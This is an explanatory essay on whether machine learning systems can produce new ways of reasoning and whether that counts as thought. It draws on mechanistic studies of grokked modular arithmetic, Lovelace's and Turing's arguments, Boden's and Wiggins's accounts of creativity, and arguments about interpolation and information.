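# Whether Machine Learning Can Produce New Ways of Reasoning, and Whether the Results Are Thoughts

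## What it means for a program to learn, and the two questions this raises

Machine learning is a way of making programs by fitting them to data instead of writing out every rule by hand. An old-fashioned chess program evaluates positions using rules that a programmer wrote. A program that learns starts with a large set of adjustable numbers, usually random, and a training routine changes them a little at a time to improve the program's outputs. Such programs now play board games, write fluent prose and produce mathematical proofs without anyone having written the strategies or proofs into them.

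This raises two questions. The first is whether anything a learning program finds is new, or only a rearrangement of its training data. The second is whether the process of finding it, or the thing found, counts as thinking. People often argue about both at once, which makes their arguments worse. This report separates the questions after describing what the makers of a learning program decide and what they leave open.

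### What the designer sets and what training settles

The designer chooses an architecture, an objective and the data. The architecture is the layout of the arithmetic that turns an input into an output, with places for adjustable numbers. The objective is a score for how good an output is. Training then runs through the data repeatedly and shifts each number in whatever direction improves the score. The result is a learned algorithm. It is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, a definite series of steps from input to output, but it is encoded in numbers that no person picked.

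In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a case small enough to trace in detail. The task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The researchers chose a one-layer transformer as the architecture, a much smaller version of the networks behind today's language models. The data were 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with the right answers. The objective rewarded correct answers, and a further penalty discouraged large numbers inside the network. The researchers specified all of this, but not how to add.

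At first the network simply memorised. It got the training pairs right and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues then took the network apart to find out how it was adding, and it was not carrying digits. It was turning a circle:

1. It converts each input *a* into a position on a circle, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113.
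2. It combines the two positions by a textbook identity, cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), and the matching one for sines. This amounts to rotating by *a* and then by *b*.
3. For every candidate answer *c* it computes cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which reaches its maximum when *c* is correct.

A single circle gives nearly the same score to the right answer and some wrong ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a sum whose answer is 13, where 12 and 14 also score highly. The network separates them by running the same calculation on five circles that turn at different speeds and adding up the scores. For example, a candidate that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost perfect, on the circle with frequency 14, but −0.99 on the circle with frequency 35, which lowers its total. Performance fell to chance when Nanda and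 colleagues deleted the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies instead. This is strong evidence that the network uses the circles to compute its answers, and that they are not just a pattern the researchers read into the numbers.

In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) kept the same architecture and training settings but changed the task from addition to multiplication modulo 113. The network again memorised first and generalised later, but it learned a different procedure. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so one can multiply by adding exponents: 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. The network had in effect sorted the numbers by exponent and then applied the circle trick to the exponents. This is a short workshop paper by one person, and Nguyen does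 not claim that this is the only procedure that would work. The mechanism appeared in about 80% of runs with different random starting numbers, and its frequencies varied from run to run. So the designer's choices narrow the range of procedures a network might learn, and the random starting numbers partly determine which one it learns.

This result is easy to overstate. The designers supplied more than sums. Nanda and colleagues found that the late jump in accuracy did not happen without the kind of penalty the designers used. The trigonometry is also centuries old. A program can find a procedure that nobody built into it but that mathematicians already know. In the philosopher Margaret Boden's terms, such a procedure is psychologically new but not historically new.

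### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the steps in between

Language models learn in two main stages. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) describes them as probabilistic models of which tokens occur in which context, a token being a word or a piece of one. They become such models in the first stage, pretraining. Suppose the training text includes "The kettle began to whistle." The model receives the first four words and assigns a probability to every possible next token, perhaps 20% to "boil" and 5% to "whistle". Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "whistle" would get a slightly higher probability. This process is repeated an enormous number of times on other pieces of text, without anyone supplying a definition of a kettle. The result is a base model.

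Reinforcement learning, the later stage, works by trial and error. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing imagined a "child machine" in which a reward signal makes the events just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment signal makes them less likely. He added that this definition presupposes no feelings in the machine. For example, a language model might make eight attempts at 47 × 23. A checking program marks the two that end in 1081, and training makes the text of those two attempts more probable. Any method that reaches 1081 earns the same reward, including a bad method that got there by chance.

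Turing also saw that if a pupil is taught only by rewards and punishments, the amount of information it receives cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so he wanted an additional channel for teaching. Pretraining is that channel for language models. A pretrained model can already write out a multiplication before the rewards begin.

A language model often writes out its working before it answers, for example "47 × 20 = 940, 47 × 3 = 141, 940 + 141 = 1081". Each piece of this text goes back in as input for the next. Such text is usually called a chain of thought, an engineering label that does not settle whether it is thought. Hidden states are the numbers that a network computes internally between its input and its output. The addition network has no chain of thought, but it has 512 hidden states in its middle layer, where Nanda and colleagues found the values of cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)).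 Anybody can read a chain of thought, since it is ordinary text, but deciphering the hidden states of even this small network took a good deal of mathematics.

### Lovelace's claim and Turing's replies

The classic denial that a machine could originate anything dates from 1843. The English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards, like a Jacquard loom. *Sketch of The Analytical Engine Invented by Charles Babbage* explained how it would work. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer from Turin, wrote the French original, and Ada Lovelace translated it and added long notes. In the last note, she warned against exaggerated ideas of the Engine, writing that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She held that it could carry out any task people could give it instructions for, but could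 not discover mathematical truths before people did.

Lovelace's claim is narrower than people tend to assume. She thought people had to know the procedure beforehand, but not the answer. In the note before it, she pointed out that the Engine could solve a formula nobody had worked out in advance, as long as "we know the series of operations to be gone through". She even thought this might be where the Engine was most valuable, since some results might be out of reach by hand.

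Her words regained attention a century later. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) traces the revival to the physicist Douglas Hartree, who disliked the phrase "electronic brain" and quoted her in a 1949 book. Turing gave several replies the following year.

Turing's best-known reply to Lovelace is that machines take him by surprise "with great frequency". He admits this is largely because he calculates in a hurried, slipshod way, but he also makes the serious point that people don't see all the consequences of a fact as soon as they learn it, so there can be real merit in working them out. This doesn't answer Lovelace, because she had already allowed for results that nobody expects. Delacroix's 2021 comment *What got lost in translation* makes a related complaint, that Turing replaced the ability to originate with the ability to surprise, which rainbows also have.

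Turing also asks who can be sure that his own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching", or the effect of well-known general principles. If a debt to teaching is enough to disqualify the machine, it disqualifies nearly everyone, though this does not show that machines originate anything. A critic can still answer that people and programs produce different things from what they are taught, but the argument then has to be about what those differences are. In a 1948 report, Turing had sensibly suggested that a teacher may be pleased with a pupil's discoveries but would not claim credit for them "unless he had actually communicated them". By that standard, Nanda and colleagues cannot claim credit for the circle, because they communicated some 3,800 sums to their network but not the circle itself.

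Of the replies to Lovelace, the one about learning answers her on her own terms. In a 1951 radio talk, Turing granted that a machine can only do what people order it to do, but denied that they must know what their orders will lead to, any more than a gardener needs to understand germination. In his 1950 paper, he considers how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules describe everything it will ever do. He answers that learning changes only more modest rules, valid for a time, and invites a comparison with the Constitution of the United States. In a modern network, the training routine and the architecture stay fixed while the adjustable numbers change. Turing adds that a machine's teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

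This seems right, and it is fair to Lovelace, who was describing a particular engine that did not learn. Menabrea had gone further and said that the engine must exclude "all methods of trial and guess-work", a phrase that fairly describes how reinforcement learning works. Turing thought that Lovelace's dictum was true of the computers of his day, as people then used them.

In 2001, three researchers tried to turn the learning reply into a test. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) describes their Lovelace Test, which a program passes if it produces an output by a process it can repeat, and its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how. One criticism is that nothing can pass, because a designer with enough time could always work out the explanation, even for a system that learns. If "cannot explain" instead means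 "cannot yet explain", the addition network counted as originating its procedure only until Nanda and colleagues published their explanation. That is odd, because whether something is original should not depend on how much investigators have worked out.

### Output, procedure and state

Much of this exchange becomes easier with three things held apart. Ask the addition network for 100 + 20. The output is 7. The procedure is the rotation of circles, the same for every pair of inputs. The state is the particular set of values that the network's numbers have at one moment during this one calculation. (Turing's 1948 report used the word in much this way: to describe a machine's behaviour completely is to say how each state follows from the one before and from whatever comes in from outside.)

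A program's output and its procedure need not both be new. A calculator that multiplies two fifty-digit numbers nobody has multiplied before gives a new output by an old procedure, which would not have impressed Lovelace. The addition network gives outputs that a patient child could check, but its makers had to discover its procedure afterwards. The word "thought" is also ambiguous. It can mean the activity of thinking something through, the state of thinking that the answer is 7, or the content of that state, namely that the answer is 7. Saying that a machine has had "a new thought" may therefore mean any of several things.

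### Why the two questions are separate

Turing expected his critic to reply that any surprise was due to Turing's own creative mental act and reflected no credit on the machine. He observed that this reply leads back to the argument from consciousness and "far from the idea of surprise". Delacroix's proposal also shifts from originality to the mind. She holds that originating something takes "creative autonomy", the ability to interpret a set of expectations and make them one's own, whereas a pupil who has mastered long division has only "operational" autonomy. That may be a good account of what people admire in artists, but it makes originality depend by definition on the maker's mind, so we can no longer ask whether a mindless process has made something new.

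It should be possible to ask. All four combinations of answers make sense:

- New, with thought: a mathematician proves a theorem that nobody had proved before.
- New, without thought: natural selection produced the first eye.
- Not new, with thought: a pupil works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles.
- Not new, without thought: a pocket calculator displays 12 for 7 + 5.

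Anyone who suspects that calculators think, in some minimal sense, can replace the calculator in the last line with a car's mileage counter. The examples only have to be coherent, and they don't settle whether novelty is some evidence of thought.

The two questions also call for different inquiries. To find out whether a program's result is new, one compares it with the training data and with what people had already done. The program's inner workings matter only if the claim is that the procedure is new. To find out whether the program was thinking, one needs an account of what thinking is, and the result need not be new. Even a full description of the program's workings may not be enough, because two people can agree on every step of the addition network's computation and still disagree about whether any of it is thought.

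## What makes a piece of reasoning new

Most pupils asked to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 will start with 1 + 2 + 3 and keep going. Suppose one pupil notices instead that 1 and 100 make 101, that 2 and 99 also make 101, and that there are fifty such pairs. She multiplies 50 by 101 to get 5,050. Her teacher has known this method for years and many textbooks include it, but nobody had shown it to her.

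Whether she has reasoned in a new way depends on the kind of novelty. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, calls an idea psychologically new if it is new to the person who has it, and historically new if nobody has had it before. The pupil's idea is only psychologically new. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl deserves credit for imagination even though Shakespeare had the idea first, unless an adult had been mentioning parts of it in conversation. That exception is important for programs because their training data may have contained the parts.

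Novelty alone is easy to produce. Anyone who types sixty random letters has almost certainly made a string that nobody has typed before, since there are about 10⁸⁵ possibilities, but the string is worthless. Boden therefore requires a creative idea to be surprising and valuable as well as new. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* (Budd and Scarfe, 2026) reports a definition from a team led by Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind that excludes the random letters without mentioning value. Under this definition, an open-ended system produces things that are novel, meaning that an observer cannot predict them from what came before, and learnable, meaning that seeing more of them makes later ones easier to predict. Random letters are not learnable, because seeing a million of them doesn't help an observer guess the next one, whereas a classmate who has seen the pupil's trick can use it to sum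 the numbers from 1 to 1,000.

### New to whom, and new in what

A learning program's reasoning can be new to its designer, new relative to its training data, or new to the whole field. For the pupil, the equivalents are her teacher, her lessons and mathematics. What is new can be the answer, the strategy, the procedure or a concept. The answer is the final result, here 5,050. The strategy is the general plan, here to regroup the numbers so that every group has the same total. The procedure is the repeatable series of steps that carries out the plan, here to pair the first number with the last and so on inward, count the pairs, and multiply that count by the total of one pair. A concept is an idea needed to state the problem or the method.

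| What is new | Example | To the designer or teacher | To the training data or lessons | To the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | A calculator's product of two fifty-digit numbers that nobody had multiplied | New | No training data | New |
| Strategy | The pupil's regrouping of 1 to 100 | Known | New | Known |
| Procedure | The addition network's rotating circles | Unforeseen | New | Known |
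| Concept | The chemist Kekulé's idea of a ring-shaped molecule | New | New | New |

Many disputes about machine novelty come from people looking at different cells of this table. One person may call the addition network's procedure new relative to its training data while another calls it old relative to the field, and both are right.

### Combining, exploring and transforming

Boden also sorts creativity by how the idea comes about. Combining means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Exploring means working within a conceptual space, her term for a shared style of thinking with rules for what belongs to it, such as a school of painting or a theory of molecules. The explorer finds things that the rules always allowed but nobody had noticed.

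Transforming a conceptual space means changing the rules that define it. Boden's standard example is benzene. Under the rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms open at both ends, benzene could not be a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé had to drop the requirement that the string be open to propose that it was one, and a branch of chemistry followed.

Boden has sometimes reserved real originality for this last kind. *Creativity identified with transformation* quotes her as saying that an idea is merely novel if the same rules that produce familiar ideas could also have produced it. In her 2009 article, she takes a broader and more plausible view. She writes that most of what historically creative artists and scientists do is exploration, and that Shakespeare's images are combinations.

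Combining and exploring are also easier to measure. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers these two but not transformation. The researchers trained small models on artificial tasks and computed the share of outputs that made sense, did not appear in the training set and did not repeat one another. For example, a model that wrote 100 puns would score 0.25 if 60 of them worked, 20 of those were copies from its training set, and the other 40 included only 25 different puns.

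### Wiggins's version

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins thought that Boden's account could be made exact. Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, divides it into four parts:

- a universe, *U*, of every item that anyone could conceive, finished or unfinished;
- rules, *R*, that pick out which items in *U* belong to the conceptual space;
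- a technique, *T*, by which a particular creator moves from some items to others;
- a way of judging, *E*, which items are worth having.

When an expert organist and a struggling student harmonise a hymn tune in the style of Bach, they work under the same *R*, the rules of Bach's harmony, but the organist has a much better *T*.

Separating *R* from *T*, which Boden had combined, shows that an item can lie inside the space but be out of a creator's reach, because no series of steps the creator knows leads to it. A new technique may reach it without changing the rules of the space. The pupil's discovery, for example, changed only her way of using the laws of arithmetic. Much new reasoning in mathematics must be like this, since a new proof has to obey the same logic as the old ones. A program's reasoning can therefore be new without breaking the rules of its subject.

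Kekulé did change *R*. He did not change *E*: chemists preferred the ring because it explained their data better, by standards they already held.

Wiggins's main result is that transforming a space is the same activity as exploring one, carried out among sets of rules. *R* and *T* are themselves sets of sentences in some language, and the possible sentences of that language form their own universe. One can search this universe like any other, given rules for which sets of sentences are well formed, a technique for getting from one set to the next, and a way of judging them. His minimum standard is that a new set must let in at least one new item that *E* values. Kekulé, for example, moved from the rule "open chains only" to the rule "open or closed chains".

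Boden replies that exploring and transforming still differ, because exploring keeps the original rules and transforming changes some of them. She is right, and Wiggins can agree. But his result weakens the common complaint that programs "only search a space" their designers gave them. If the space contains sets of rules, then searching it includes transforming them, and Kekulé's discovery can also be described as a search.

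Wiggins also doubts that transformation is always the greater achievement. A change of rules might allow only one new item, and a dull one, while an explorer might find something that no rival's technique could reach. He requires a transforming creator to be "in some sense aware" of its own rules, and calls anything else serendipity. Like Delacroix's requirement of autonomy, this makes novelty depend on the maker's mind. His formal system doesn't need the awareness requirement, because one can compare the rules before and after a change without knowing whether anyone was aware of them.

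### If nobody has written the space down

All this assumes a definite set of rules to change. Boden herself says that the rules of a conceptual space are usually "largely, or even wholly, implicit". She also says that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming, since even a trivial change of rule allows something that was impossible before. Ritchie (2006), in *The transformational creativity hypothesis*, concluded that both "conceptual space" and "transformation" were still too vague to support claims that evidence could refute.

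Kekulé's ring is hard to classify because nobody had settled which rule defined the chemists' space. If the rule was that carbon atoms form open chains, he transformed the space, but if it was only that each carbon atom has four bonds, the ring was already in the space and he explored it. Games have written rules, and *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) accordingly classes move 37, a celebrated move by the Go program AlphaGo, as exploratory. But if the space is taken to be the moves that strong players thought worth considering, the same move looks more like a transformation.

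One response is to write the space down. In *Transformational Creativity in Science*, Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025) draw a scientific field as a diagram with arrows from each rule to whatever it depends on, ending in axioms that depend on nothing. They measure how much a change could transform the field by counting the rules that depend on the altered one, and they prove that the highest count always belongs to an axiom. Any rule that isn't an axiom depends on another, and that other rule has a higher count because its dependents include the first rule and everything that depends on it.

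Their example is Euclid's parallel postulate, which says that through a point off a line there is exactly one parallel to it. Without the postulate, a triangle's angles are not guaranteed to add up to 180 degrees. But given the rest of ordinary geometry, one can instead assume the 180-degree sum and derive the postulate. The two then change places in the diagram and their counts change, though the geometry is the same. So the method measures how the field is written down. The researchers say it may suit formal subjects best.

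*Universe of Thoughts* (2025) separates the requirements of a single problem from the assumptions that can be changed, changes an assumption, and then looks for a solution under the new set. This is more practical than mapping the whole field, but a change counts only if it opens a "meaningfully different" region of solutions, and someone has to judge what is meaningful.

The objection therefore succeeds against any general claim that machines can or cannot transform conceptual spaces. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) make such a claim in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. They hold that agents built on language models combine and explore but do not transform, yet they also say that the problem of testing for transformation may be unsolvable. Their claim depends on an argument about how language models work, without a test to confirm it.

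### Strong novelty in science

Philosophers of science instead ask how much a machine's result changes what a field knows, and call a result strongly novel when the change is large. *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion's forthcoming paper in *Synthese*, sets out two demanding versions of this idea. Emanuele Ratti distinguishes results that extend a family of biological models, results that require revising it, and results that change the concepts biologists use to describe what they study. He argues that machine learning produces only extensions, because people use existing concepts to label the training examples or to interpret the output. Florian Boge allows that machine learning might prompt radical changes of concept, but thinks that people would have to supply most of the understanding.

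Champion replies that a label leaves much unexplained. Researchers trained a network on locations with familiar labels to predict where aftershocks follow an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.849, against 0.583 for existing theory. The researchers then found that three physical quantities accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions. Seismologists already knew what an aftershock was, but the work gave them a reason to look for a better theory of where aftershocks occur. This seems to me a fair rebuttal of the claim that old labels rule out new concepts, though it isn't an example of a new concept.

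Champion also thinks that a change of concepts is only one kind of strong novelty. A result can overturn an expectation, reduce a wide uncertainty, or raise a possibility that nobody had considered. A result can also be strongly novel because it comes from data with little help from the theory of the thing under study, as when a program sorts galaxies without using astronomers' existing classes. Her example of an overturned expectation comes from an ordinary computer search for designs of quantum optics experiments, which found a way to link particles of light in ten dimensions with equipment that physicists expected to reach nine at most. Strong novelty thus depends on results and their effect on a field, so a program can achieve it with an old procedure.

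### A working test for a new procedure

To judge the procedure itself, one can do without a map of the space and compare it with the procedures in a particular body of data. It counts as new relative to that data if:

1. it is absent from the data;
2. it is no small edit of a procedure found there;
3. it works on cases where the procedures found there fail.

Patent offices use a similar test. Franceschelli and Musolesi point out that most patent laws require an invention to be useful, not previously disclosed, and not obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field.

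The pupil's method passes the test relative to her lessons, which taught her to add one number after another but not to pair them. Adding downwards from 100 would have been a small edit, but pairing removes the running total. It also works on sums that would take too long the old way. For the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, she multiplies 500,000 by 1,000,001, while a classmate making one addition a second would need more than eleven days. Her method fails relative to mathematics textbooks, because they already contain it. The random letters fail the test because they don't solve any problem.

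*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains a set of mathematics problems that comes close to this test. In one training problem, a model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. Adding the cases with three, two and one c gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130. The matching test problem asks for the number of words of length *n* that can be made from three letters, each available *n* − 1 times. It is much quicker to count all 3*ⁿ* words and subtract the three that use only one letter. Extra training on the strategies from the training problems brought little or no improvement on test problems of this kind, though the models date from 2025. Counting everything and subtracting is also a standard textbook method, so a model that switched to it would have gone beyond the extra training but probably not beyond its pretraining.

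That difficulty is general. Nagarajan and colleagues note that originality is hard to establish once a model has seen the whole internet. A search of the data can find matching words but miss the same procedure in another notation, so it is usually easier to prove that a procedure isn't new than that it is. There is also no agreed way to measure a "small edit". Kekulé's change, for example, takes one word to state. Experts have to judge whether someone who knew the old procedure would have found the change obvious, and they may disagree.

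The test also misses some new procedures. A second proof of a known theorem may use a new method but prove nothing that the first didn't. Passing the test relative to the training data also doesn't show that a procedure is new to the field, or how much credit belongs to the person who posed the problem. The addition network passes relative to its training data, which offered no method except looking up sums, but this doesn't show that it was thinking.

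## The argument that learned systems only recombine their training data

A common objection is that no learned program can really pass such a test, because everything it produces comes from what went into it. Jeffrey Heninger, who has written for the research group AI Impacts, defends this view in his 2024 essay *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*. He predicts that a program trained only on Euclidean geometry will not invent hyperbolic geometry, and that an image model trained only on photographs and naturalistic art will not invent cubism. He thinks that people can do such things, but that neural networks, the layered learned algorithms behind today's language models, can only recombine what they receive.

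The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A network's architecture, its training data, its prompt and any random numbers it draws together fix its output. (The prompt is whatever the user supplies for that run.)
2. Whatever a set of inputs fixes contains nothing beyond those inputs.
3. So a network's output is never new.

The first premise is roughly true. Running the same network twice with the same prompt and the same random numbers produces the same output. But the premise lists four inputs, while the conclusion people usually draw concerns only the training data. A prompt can contain information that was not in the training data, such as measurements a chemist made the night before.

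The larger problem is that the word "contains" is ambiguous. It could mean that the output consists of old parts, that it lies between old examples, that it carries no information that wasn't in the inputs, or that it is a copy. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

### What the addition network had to go on

The network that learned addition modulo 113 is a good test because we know exactly what was in its training data. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), which uses the same split, lists about 3,830 sums for training and 8,939 held back. Each training item was just three numbers, such as (100, 20, 7).

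Nanda and colleagues presented each number in the training data as a separate symbol, a row of 113 slots with a 1 in one slot and 0 in the rest. Nothing in this format indicates that 20 comes after 19. Replacing each number with its own arbitrary word would have conveyed the same information.

Suppose (100, 20, 7) was one of the sums held back. The trained network gives each candidate answer *c* a score that is close to

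score(*c*) = Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Each *k* is one of the five circles. On the circle with *k* = 14, every step of 1 turns through 14/113 of a full turn, or about 44.6°. A hundred steps go round twelve times and stop at 140.2°. Twenty steps stop at 172.0°. Together they make 312.2°, which is where seven steps stop too. The network gets there by multiplying and subtracting:

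cos(140.2° + 172.0°) = (−0.77)(−0.99) − (0.64)(0.14) = 0.67,

and 0.67 is the cosine of 312.2°. With the five circles weighted equally, which is a slight simplification, three of the candidates score as follows.

| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
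| 23 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 23 and 104, which tie, and 7 scores well above both. A formula of this kind, with fitted weights, accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's real scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the real scores with the formula's, the network's error on unseen sums went down.

In one sense, this method was in the data. In the sums, raising either number by 1 moves the answer along by one place, and after 112 the answer returns to 0. Anyone who studied enough of the triples could work out that the 113 symbols form a ring, which a method using circles suits well.

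But no triple contains an angle, a cosine or a step of working, and other methods also fit the triples. A look-up table fits all 3,830 of them perfectly, and so does ordinary addition followed by subtracting 113 where necessary. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites earlier work in which networks without attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in its input, learned to add without these trigonometric identities. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), however, found the identities again in an image-generating network that had learned the sums from pictures. The pattern in the sums evidently makes networks more likely to learn the trigonometric method, but whether they do also depends on their architecture.

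### Built from old parts

If "contains nothing beyond" means that the output consists of parts that already existed, the second premise is true but does not rule out novelty. People also write new sentences with existing words and reason in new ways with existing methods. A new proof uses old rules of logic and usually old theorems, and the pupil who paired 1 with 100 used the addition and multiplication her teacher had taught her.

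Heninger makes a stronger claim, using the word "span" from the mathematics of vectors. If vectors are pictured as arrows, their span is every point one can reach by stretching them and laying them end to end. Two arrows lying flat on a table may reach every point of the tabletop, but never a point above it. He claims that neural networks stay within the span of their training data, whereas whoever first invented language or hyperbolic geometry went outside the span of what they had learned.

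Whether a system has only recombined its training data depends on what counts as the pieces being recombined. Strong chess programs push the pawns at the edge of the board more often than grandmasters used to, and grandmasters later learned the idea from them. Heninger counts this as a recombination of chess moves, not a novel strategy. By that standard, every strategy humans have found is also a recombination of moves. Heninger acknowledges the difficulty and grants that talking about different levels may make his claim "much less interesting".

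Heninger answers that the set of small parts is sometimes too large to search, and his best example is Nicaraguan Sign Language. In 1977 Nicaragua opened a school for deaf children, most of whom had only a few hundred home-made signs. The school grew from 40 pupils to 400 by 1983, and none of its teachers could sign. By 1986 the pupils had a new language with its own grammar. Heninger argues that a few hundred children could not have found a grammar in under ten years by searching through possible gestures.

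That seems right, and it's a good argument against exhaustive search. But learned programs don't search exhaustively either. The addition network was trained without trying every setting of its numbers. The children show that something much better than blind search exists, but not that only people have it.

### Between old examples

People also say that learned programs merely interpolate, meaning they fill gaps between their examples. For instance, someone who measured a plant at 10 cm on Monday and 14 cm on Wednesday might interpolate a height of 12 cm for Tuesday.

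The exact version of this idea uses the convex hull. The hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the hull of three is a triangle. For points scattered on paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, the hull is the set of all weighted averages of the points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A new point inside the hull is a case of interpolation, and one outside it is a case of extrapolation.

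In two dimensions, most new points land inside a rubber band stretched around the old ones, once there are enough old ones. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that in high dimensions new points hardly ever land inside the equivalent boundary. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, is a point in 150,528 dimensions.

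A new point can be inside the hull only if none of its measurements is higher or lower than all the earlier ones. With 999 earlier points, the chance that a given measurement is a new high or low is 2 in 1,000. With 1,000 independent measurements, the chance that none of them is a new high or low is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 13%, and even then the point may be outside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a theorem that Balestriero and colleagues cite implies that the probability that a new point falls outside the hull approaches 1 as *d* grows, if there are fewer than 2^(*d*/2)/*d* earlier points. At *d* = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

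A defender of interpolation can reply that it may happen among the hidden states, after the network has simplified each picture, rather than among raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues checked this with an image network that reduces every picture to 512 numbers. They compared test pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection, with about a million training pictures. When they used only 10 of the 512 numbers, 90% of the test pictures fell inside the hull of the training pictures. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, only 1% did.

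Taken literally, the claim that learned programs only interpolate is false, but that is weak evidence that they do anything new. Making one pixel of a training photograph brighter than it is in any other training photograph puts the result outside the hull, but nobody would call it original. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) concluded that computing the hull is useless when there are more dimensions than examples, because almost everything falls outside it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that test pictures lie outside the hull, but calls the extent of the extrapolation "significant yet limited".

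The addition network is a clearer example of the same point. All 8,939 of its held-back sums lie outside the hull of the training sums, because no weighted average of other pairs can put a full 1 in both the slot for 100 and the slot for 20. They were outside it both early in training, when the network got most of them wrong, and later, when it got nearly all of them right. So we can't tell from their position whether the network was remembering sums or turning circles.

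A critic can still claim that outputs stay close to the training data in some looser sense. That may well be true of many outputs, but the claim needs a measure of closeness that disregards trivial differences, such as bright pixels, and counts new methods as significant. Defining one raises the old problem of deciding what counts as a small edit.

### No information added

The most respectable version of the argument comes from information theory. The mutual information between two things, *I*, measures how many bits of uncertainty about one of them disappear when we learn the other. Let *W* be some fact about the world, *X* the data we collect about it, and *Y* anything made from *X* without another look at *W*. The data processing inequality is then

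*I*(*Y*; *W*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *W*).

Suppose someone repeatedly tosses a fair coin in a locked room and shouts each result through the door to a listener, who mishears one result in ten and writes down what they hear. Each toss produces one bit of information, and the listener's notes contain about 0.53 bits of it. No program that has only those notes can raise that figure.

This limit is real and applies to every learned program, but it is a limit on facts about *W*, and reasoning mostly doesn't add such facts. A related result is that a deterministic procedure, one with no element of chance, cannot increase the total information in its input. By that measure, a mathematician who derives a theorem from axioms adds nothing, because the axioms already determine the theorem. The theorem can still be new to people because, as Turing remarked, they don't see all the consequences of a fact at once.

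Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat this as a sign that the standard measures assume the wrong observer, one with unlimited computing power. They propose a measure for observers who have a time limit. Imagine describing a set of data *X* as briefly as possible, using a program *P* that assigns probabilities to the data and runs within a time *T*. The description has two parts, the program itself and the extra bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. The best program minimises the total:

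*P** = argmin { |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)] }.

The length of *P** is the epiplexity of the data, the amount of structure that this observer can find in them. The remaining bits still look random to the observer. A long run of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("each side has probability one half") does as well as any other. The repeating sequence 010101... also has almost none. Data have high epiplexity only if a long program does better than any short one.

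Computation can create new structure for an observer with limited computing time. Finzi and colleagues showed this with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and its two neighbours'. They ran three rules, all about equally short to write down, for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained networks to predict the last row from the first. The networks quickly learned to predict the results of rule 15 completely. They learned nothing about rule 30 because they could not distinguish its results from randomness. On rule 54, they kept improving as they got more computing time, and the measured epiplexity was high.

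They also quote the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever on murder mysteries. A model that can predict the name of the culprit must have worked it out from the clues. The book's author didn't have to do that, because she could choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards. This bears on whether a method must come from the data, since predicting a text may require a method that nobody used to write it.

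To test this, the researchers generated sequences of 512 symbols from a table giving the probability that each of eight symbols would follow another. They showed a network part of the table and hid the rest. To predict well, the network had to look up the visible probabilities and estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. Its final error matched the lowest that a network doing both could achieve. The program that generated the sequences only looked up probabilities, so the network learned the estimating procedure in training.

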